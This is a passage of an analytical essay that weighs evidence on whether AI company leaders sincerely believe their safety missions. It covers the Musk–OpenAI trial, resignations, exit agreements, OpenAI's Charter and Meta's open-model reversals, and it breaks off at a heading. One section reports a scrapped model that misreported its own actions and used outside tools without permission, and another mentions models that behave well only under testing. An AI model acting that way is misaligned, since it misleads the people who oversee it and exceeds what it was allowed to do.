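The trial began on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of live testimony. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer called the case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk's side promised to appeal (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

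A ruling on the merits would have been only slight evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. The court had to consider whether Musk's $38 million in donations created a charitable trust with enforceable conditions, and leaders could break or meet such conditions whether or not they were sincere. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in 2025, she called the trust question a "toss-up" and the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient.

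Musk also claimed a mission, so the same tests apply to him. He argued that AGI was so risky that a nonprofit should develop it. But in November 2015 he had suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, and in 2017 he wanted to own most of the for-profit version. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that in 2025 he led investors in an unsuccessful $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, and that he now develops AGI at SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls.

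In Musk's favour, he turned down several offers of OpenAI shares and asked for any damages to go to charity. But a victory would have severely weakened one of his main rivals. His record suggests he objected more to other people being in charge than to profit, though his motives do not change what Brockman wrote.

### The Sutskever memos and the Amodei notes

The trial also included a video deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also described Musk as "creating chaos" among the company's executives.

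A month earlier, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had reported similar complaints in the New Yorker, using two sets of private papers. In 2023 Sutskever had gathered about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material to show his fellow directors why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. He sent the material as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Tech Brew describes the other set as more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

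Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either set, but described an accumulation of smaller incidents, such as Altman offering two people the same job or misleading colleagues about safety requirements. The incident most clearly connected to the mission concerns OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. During negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei put protecting this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found an added clause letting Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. According to Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not remember this.

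If Amodei's account is right, Altman gave up one of the most expensive parts of the mission when a large investment depended on doing so. That would be fairly strong evidence against his sincerity, because a company that merged with a rival for humanity's sake would lose almost everything its investors had paid for. But Amodei went on to found OpenAI's main competitor. The contract would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation.

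According to the investigation, Altman also made the race argument to US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017. He warned them about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised to send some to one official but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. China had announced large ambitions in AI that July, so he may have been exaggerating a danger he believed in, but a leader who only wanted the money would have exaggerated in the same way.

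OpenAI executives discussed getting countries to bid against each other to fund the company, so that no government would feel safe refusing. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, said they dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. He believed that losing staff always worried Altman more than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman told the New Yorker that he had not been serious about the idea.

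Both sets of papers have weaknesses. People who keep notes on a colleague's lies tend not to record when he was honest. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that much of his material had come from Murati, and that the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out that Sutskever and Amodei both later founded AI companies. But the two were never close friends and reached similar conclusions years apart, which makes it less likely that either invented the pattern.

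Altman did not accept that he had abandoned safety. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In a later statement he said that running an AI company required a heightened level of integrity and that he felt the weight of the responsibility every day. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that the company's alignment team was one of its largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power.

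In 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. His remark about vibes suggests that he no longer feels that fear as strongly, or never fully felt it. He could still sincerely believe that OpenAI's products will benefit everyone, which is closer to how the company now states its mission.

The allegations of dishonesty against Altman mainly affect how much weight his statements deserve. A habit of misleading colleagues would not prove that he disbelieves the mission. But someone who tells people what they want to hear would claim to believe in it whether or not he did, so his statements would be almost no evidence of whether he believes in it.

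### Resignations at OpenAI

Employees know things that outsiders don't, including which requests managers refused and what executives said in meetings. A well-paid researcher who resigns over such knowledge also gives something up, so the resignation can be credible evidence of what the researcher believes. It is only indirect evidence of the leader's beliefs.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of the Superalignment team, both left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders. Yet in 2023 he had said that Altman was not the right person to have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Fortune (2025). He may have changed his mind, but he was more likely being polite, so his farewell is almost no evidence of what he believed.

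Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI and said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described people giving up individually, not a coordinated protest.

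If ordinary turnover were 15% a year, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a year, so 14 departures in less time would be far above normal. But once the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had closed the team, others had ordinary reasons to look for work elsewhere, so the 14 departures were not independent judgements. The count was also Kokotajlo's own estimate, and he was already a critic of the company when he gave it.

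### The price of speaking

For years, OpenAI made it expensive for former staff to criticise the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that its exit agreement barred departing staff from ever disparaging OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

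His refusal is unusually good evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose his shares when he made it. He kept them in the end because OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and released former employees from them.

The agreements also make other people's silence hard to interpret. Suppose that, without any restriction, three out of four people who leave over safety would say so publicly. Someone who left for an ordinary reason would then be four times as likely to stay quiet as someone who left over safety. Now suppose the threat of losing their shares leaves only one in 20 of those who leave over safety willing to speak. Someone who left for an ordinary reason would then be only about 1.05 times as likely to stay quiet, so silence would be almost no evidence of why a person left. The silence of most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 therefore does not show that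 they were satisfied.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Companies often use aggressive exit terms, but OpenAI had told the public that its technology could endanger everyone, and a leader who believed this should have wanted the company's safety researchers to be free to raise the alarm.

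Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to earned shares, was removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

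### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was quitting the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

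Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares at about the time the company went public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so it is hard to see a financial motive.

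Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

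An earlier departure from Anthropic also came with a warning. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both companies publicly quit within days of each other in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He also said he wanted to study poetry, so he probably had more than one reason for leaving.

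### People who stayed, returned or joined a rival

The largest display of staff opinion at OpenAI was in Altman's favour. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it days after voting for the dismissal. Brockman resigned in protest and returned with Altman.

These people also knew the company well, but many of them stood to gain from Altman's return. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. The board had also explained its decision poorly. The letter shows that employees thought OpenAI would do better with Altman than without him, but they could have thought so whether or not he believed in the mission.

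Some people who leave praise the company's safety work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He wrote that lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. This contradicts Leike's account, although Schulman had an interest in parting on good terms. He left Anthropic about six months later to join a start-up founded by Murati, and gave no sign that he was leaving in protest over safety.

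The best-known critics often had a competing business to promote.

| Person | Left | Known financial cost of leaving | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, 2020 | None made public | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | None made public | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | None made public | Joined Anthropic |
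| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares due to vest two months later | Left the industry |

Amodei, Sutskever and Leike all later competed with OpenAI, and a reputation for putting safety first helped their new employers attract staff and money. They may still be right, and researchers who care about safety have few places to work other than competing laboratories. But Kokotajlo and Coxon are better witnesses, because they gave up more and had less to gain from a reputation for safety.

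### What people who leave can know about leaders

Most people who resign know more about a company's priorities than about its leaders' beliefs. Leike could see that safety research lost out to products, but not whether Altman regretted it. A chief executive may sincerely worry about AGI and still put every launch ahead of safety testing, in which case the public is no safer than if the worry were faked.

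Coxon did comment on beliefs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He was attacking Anthropic and had no shares in it, so he had little reason to exaggerate his former colleagues' sincerity. That makes his account of their beliefs more persuasive than the company's own.

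Two people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger responded that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and added that he believed it was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team there, wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said they kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks was writing in a personal capacity, and his admission about commercial pressure was bad publicity weeks before a share sale.

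Together, these three accounts are fairly strong evidence that people at Anthropic, probably including its leaders, really think AI could be catastrophic. They are weaker evidence that the leaders have good grounds for believing the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. Coxon told Mills that he sometimes sensed an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. A motivated belief would look much like this to a colleague, and a researcher with four months at the company could not easily distinguish it from well-founded fear.

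## What happens when the stated reason for a strategy no longer applies

Even close colleagues find it hard to tell from what a leader says whether a belief is motivated or well founded. A better test is sometimes possible when events remove the reason the leader gave for a strategy. If that reason drove the strategy, the leader should reconsider the strategy. If the leader continues with it and gives a new reason, the old one probably had little influence on the choice.

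In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, so the policy changed when the reason weakened. But in June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service, and the first reason it gave was that the income would fund its research. It still mentioned misuse, and GPT-3 was much more capable, so OpenAI was not simply keeping an old policy and giving a new reason for it.

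### Good reasons to carry on

A leader may have had several reasons from the start, in which case losing one need not change the decision. Anyone can claim this afterwards, so the claim is more credible if the leader put the other reasons on record before the first one failed.

New facts can also give a company a new reason for the same strategy. A company that entered a market to keep out a careless rival might stay after the rival leaves because hospitals have come to depend on its product. An observer can ask whether the new reason would persuade someone deciding from scratch.

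Reversing a strategy can also cost more than continuing it. Suppose a company has spent $8 billion on a $10 billion data centre when its original reason for building it disappears. If the finished centre would earn $3 billion, spending the last $2 billion still makes sense. But if the company orders a second centre at full price, the money already spent on the first doesn't justify that decision. New commitments are therefore much better evidence of what leaders believe than old ones the company completes.

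The probabilities below are illustrative. Each row describes a company that keeps its strategy after the stated reason has failed.

| What the company does | If the reason drove the strategy | If it did not | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, with a reason nobody had heard before | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 (25%) |
| Continues, citing other reasons already on record | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 to 9 (44%) |
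| Expands the strategy, with a reason nobody had heard before | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 to 6 (14%) |

The same caution applies when a leader does change course. Companies quickly notice when a reason for restraint no longer applies, because dropping the restraint makes them money. A change that leaves the company worse off is harder to explain without sincere belief.

### OpenAI's argument about spare chips

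*Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's February 2023 essay for OpenAI, set out a safety case for building AGI. Altman thought a slow "takeoff", meaning a gradual move from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would be safer because people would have time to find problems and adapt. He wrote that many people at OpenAI also wanted AGI to arrive early, because they thought this would make coordination easier and would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

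A compute overhang is a stock of chips that a new kind of AI could use as soon as someone invents it. Suppose an AI that can do the work of a human researcher needs 1,000 chips. If its inventors can get a million chips, they can run 1,000 copies at once. If they wait several years and can get ten million, they can run 10,000 copies, and progress may jump before anyone has learned to control the first one. According to this argument, building AGI early is safer because there are fewer chips for it to use.

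Anyone who believes the argument has a reason to want chips to stay scarce. But in February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* said he was unlikely to raise anything like that sum, but calculated that 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. News of his planned chip venture first emerged after his brief dismissal in November 2023, nine months after the essay.

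The reasons OpenAI has given since then are different.

| Date | Plan or decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Favoured building AGI early | Fewer spare chips, so a slower takeoff |
| February 2024 | Sought huge investment in chip production | The world needs more AI infrastructure, which is crucial to economic competitiveness |
| January 2025 | Announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres | American leadership and jobs |
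| April 2026 | Defended buying computing power far ahead of revenue | "Universal prosperity" |

The last reason comes from *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) acknowledged that buying so much computing power while revenue was relatively small might "look weird". The Decoder observed that the principles also give OpenAI a rationale for its more unconventional business moves.

OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, it wrote in its 2023 essay that it also hoped AGI would increase abundance and speed up the world economy, so prosperity was not a new reason in 2026. Second, it could argue that new chips create no overhang if companies use them at once, because AI then improves in visible steps and no hidden stock of chips builds up. But chips that now answer customers' questions could later be switched to running copies of a self-improving AI, so a larger supply still makes a sudden jump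 easier.

The difficulty of reversing course explains very little here, because OpenAI signed its largest computing contracts long after the essay. Altman had also written in the essay that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models.

If the overhang argument had been important to OpenAI's strategy, Altman would have had to explain why he no longer worried about making chips abundant. Obsolete asked for that explanation in 2024. His later defences of the expansion rest on other grounds, which is fairly strong evidence that the argument had little influence on his decisions about chips. It is much weaker evidence about whether he believes in the wider mission, because someone can sincerely think AGI will make everyone richer and still have used a poor argument for building it quickly.

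### The promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In his 2023 essay, Altman cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

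Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a project. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded its safety practices slightly above OpenAI's, and in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. If that forecast had a better than even chance of being right, Anthropic was already inside the two-year window. In November 2026 it warned investors that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress, which strengthens the case.

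But a company's own forecasts are not independent evidence, and the Charter sets a high bar for AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI can also easily point to the words "before we do". If both companies had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, Anthropic would satisfy the example in the Charter, but OpenAI could argue that its rival had not come close first. The clause binds OpenAI only if its leaders admit that they are behind, and they have to persuade investors and recruits that they are not.

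The trigger's two-year forecast condition has therefore arguably been met, but it is not clear that the rival is ahead, as the trigger also requires. OpenAI has never published a method for deciding whether the conditions are met. The closest it has come to joining forces with Anthropic was in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Amodei about a merger, which he declined. They were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a rival's lead.

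OpenAI's statements about the clause since then have been ambiguous. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new corporation must publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore lists the promise to stop and assist among the commitments that survived the restructuring. Six months later, Altman left the promise out of his new principles. In them, he anticipates only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further.

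OpenAI's new principles leave out the promise to step aside, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, and Willison (2026) found that its text had not changed since at least March 2019. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore goes too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Still, Altman promised in the new principles to be open about "when, how, and why" they change, and he did not explain the omission.

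Altman came closer to addressing the subject in October 2026, when he described three possible endgames to his staff. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, gives them as follows:

- An international body would enforce safety rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.
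- The main laboratories would merge or pool their work in a consortium, an idea Altman named after Demis Hassabis.
- One developer would achieve self-improving AI and use its economic power to deprive everyone else of chips.

Altman favoured the international body and called the last outcome "terrible". The consortium most resembles the Charter's promise, since it too would replace a race with a joint effort. But Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, 龙's Chinese account of the same meeting, adds that some employees heard his description of the last outcome as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. If they were right, Altman may not consider Anthropic the kind of project the Charter describes.

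Altman's public reasoning about competition has also changed. He and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI's Charter had treated a race in the late stages of AGI development as a danger. The two views are compatible if competition is healthy early on and becomes dangerous in those late stages. But Altman and Brockman also proposed limits on superintelligence in the same essay, so they evidently thought the dangerous stage was near enough to plan for.

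OpenAI has neither acted on the promise nor withdrawn it. This is mild evidence against sincerity, because a sincere leader might do the same while waiting for a clearer trigger, but a pretender certainly would. The promise requires no sacrifice until someone acts on it. Outsiders would learn much more if OpenAI published how it would judge whether a rival is close and who would make that judgement.

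### Meta's open models

Meta also gave a public-interest reason for its strategy. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that developers should release their AI models openly, so that anyone could download and adapt them. He said this would spread AI's benefits, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make the technology safer by exposing it to more scrutiny.

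He was also open about his commercial reasons. Selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) recalls that Zuckerberg compared closed AI to the proprietary versions of Unix, an operating system that later lost ground to the freely available Linux. If Meta alone used its Llama models, he wrote, it would "fare no better than the closed variants of Unix".

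Zuckerberg began to retreat from open release a year later, in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He told investors the same day that Meta had never released everything, that its largest models were impractical for most outsiders, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said some later models in the family would be open.

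By then Meta had more to lose by giving its work away, and investors wanted a return on its spending. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* cites Reuters on a $14.3 billion deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and on pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for some engineers.

Zuckerberg's public-spirited reasons still applied in April 2026. Power was at least as likely to concentrate then as in July 2024, and probably more likely. If worry about concentrated power had driven the strategy, Meta should have been reluctant to close its best model. Only the commercial reason, that openness cost Meta little, had weakened.

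Safety might still explain the change. In an April 2024 interview, before his essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta would stop releasing its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible. He stated that condition in advance, which counts in his favour. But on 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer openly. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, using Muse Spark as the larger model. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) described the two as nearly identical. If Muse Spark had been too dangerous to release in April, Meta would have needed to explain why such a similar model was safe four months later.

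Reports differ on what Meta planned next. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release the weights of an updated version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, while the Oman Observer reported that Muse Spark would stay closed. Both could be right if Meta meant to open only the newer version.

When Meta returned to open models, Zuckerberg again warned in an essay against leaving advanced AI to a select few companies, institutions or governments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune also saw a commercial motive, because Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness would set the company apart.

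Meta was therefore open when it needed developers to adopt Llama, closed when it hoped to compete at the top, and open again when it was behind. Zuckerberg's argument about power was prominent in both open periods but did not keep Meta open in between. This is fairly strong evidence that the argument had little influence on the decisions, although he may well believe it. His commercial reasons predict Meta's conduct better, and to his credit, he stated some of them from the start.

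### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's early restraint also depended on a reason that later weakened. In *Core views*, its March 2023 statement, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Amodei cited a similar worry as his reason for holding back the first Claude.

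Releasing Claude after ChatGPT came out was consistent with that reason. But it is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that was only waiting for its product to be ready would have launched at about the same time.

The loss of its reason for holding back could explain why Anthropic caught up with its rivals, but it does less to explain why the company then tried to get far ahead of them. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". When it launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it advertised better results than its rivals on most common tests.

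Anthropic had publicly argued that safety research needs frontier models. That argument predates Opus, but it doesn't explain why the company would try to sell the best model.

The dispute over whether releasing Opus broke a promise concerns a private assurance about the frontier that Amodei reportedly gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor. In its published position, Anthropic said only that it did not want to speed up progress, and it never ruled out releasing the most capable model.

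"Advance the frontier" could also mean different things. If it meant selling a model better than any other on the market, Anthropic probably broke its promise by releasing Opus. If it meant making the whole field move faster, Anthropic could argue that Opus only modestly improved on the year-old GPT-4 and that OpenAI was already working on something better, though nobody outside the companies could check the claim about OpenAI.

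Moskovitz invested in 2021, so Amodei may have given him an honest account of a policy that made sense before ChatGPT. A leader whose reasons had changed could easily have shown this by telling the people who had relied on the old policy and publishing the new one. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026. But it had never written down a rule about the frontier, so it could drop the rule, if there was one, without announcing it. The episode is weak evidence against sincerity, and a dated email or investor memo from 2021 could change that assessment either way.

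### A change of course that cost something

In most of these cases, the new course suited the company's business. OpenAI's decision to scrap a model in September 2026 is more likely to be a case of a leader giving something up because the facts had changed.

OpenAI has long justified frequent model releases by arguing that society learns to handle AI by using it while the stakes are fairly low. In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". So before OpenAI had to decide whether to change this strategy, it had publicly stated a condition for doing so.

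GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. It was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI scrapped the release and decided to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

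By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up the income and attention that a better model would have brought. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. A company that released models only to stay ahead would have been tempted to launch the model with a warning.

But the loss was probably modest. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. An assistant that misreports its own actions is also a poor product, especially for businesses that give it access to their systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the decision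 as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up. After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, a cautious leader who only pretended to believe in the mission might also have cancelled the release to avoid bad publicity.

OpenAI also cancelled one model without changing its strategy, since it went straight on to more capable ones. The cancellation is moderate evidence that its leaders mean what they say about unsafe releases. The evidence would be stronger if the flaw were something customers would never notice, such as behaving well only during safety tests, because OpenAI would then have had no commercial reason to hold the model back.

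## Promises to slow down if others do

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its rivals. During 2026, though, several AI leaders also said that they would slow down much further if other companies did the same. This is a conditional commitment to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, usually by agreement among developers. Leaders don't have to act on the promise while rivals keep racing, so even a leader who has no intention of slowing down can make it.

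### Why the promise is hard to test

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. In the table, the believer thinks racing is dangerous and most wants both companies to slow down. The pretender wants to win and prefers to race no matter what the rival does. A higher number means the leader likes the outcome more.

| Leader's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
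| Believer slows | 4 | 1 |
| Believer races | 3 | 2 |
| Pretender slows | 2 | 1 |
| Pretender races | 4 | 3 |

A leader who believes the mission justification and one who only pretends to will both race if a rival races. They behave differently only if the rival slows down, because the believer then slows too, while the pretender pulls ahead. As long as nobody expects the rival to slow, both can safely promise to slow down if it does, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little help in telling them apart.

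The believer also needs to know whether the rival has really slowed. If the chance of that is p, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The believer therefore slows only if p is above one half. A sincere leader has good reason to ask for proof that rivals have slowed, but a pretender can ask for the same proof and hope that nobody finds a way to provide it.

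Observers can look for four differences in conduct.

- **Precision.** A believer wants rivals to know exactly what would satisfy the condition. A pretender does better if it stays vague.
- **Effort.** If both companies switch from racing to slowing, the believer's outcome improves from 2 to 4 and the pretender's falls from 3 to 2, so only the believer should work for an agreement.
- **Steps taken without waiting.** Limited restraint may convince an equally worried rival that slowing down is safe. To a pretender it is a pure cost, unless it brings enough good publicity.
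- **Conduct once rivals agree.** The believer slows down and the pretender finds a reason not to.

A leader might prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but prefer even more to race while the others slow down. That leader would campaign for an agreement and then cheat on it, so willingness to admit inspectors is better evidence of sincerity than campaigning.

### An essay in June and a petition in July

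On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They warned that AI systems might become able to design and build their own successors, which they called full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for verifying a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

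"We expect that we would" is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left all three open. They also wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. If six developers had to agree and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would be 26%.

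They conceded that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but said this would only change who was in front. They pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. The Anthropic Institute promised to research ways of verifying a pause and to bring other companies and officials together to discuss them.

Clark told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic could have slowed down on its own, but it had dropped its promise to do so about three months earlier. It had also just raised $65 billion from investors and filed confidentially for its stock-market listing that same week. Anthropic later released the powerful model it had been withholding, according to a timeline by The Next Web. None of this broke the June commitment, since rivals had not slowed down,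 but it shows how little the commitment restrained Anthropic.

Days after the essay, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the leading laboratory could, without a treaty, stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard did not want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that this was an obvious first step for a company that did, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. His plan would prevent the leader from using its own best model to extend its lead. Howard claimed it would also freeze the frontier, but a rival could use the model to build a better one.

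In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

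These people had little to lose by signing, especially when their own bosses had signed. The petition may still have been useful. Schulman thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and in the table, a believer becomes willing to slow down once the rival seems likely enough to do the same.

### September: agreement within hours

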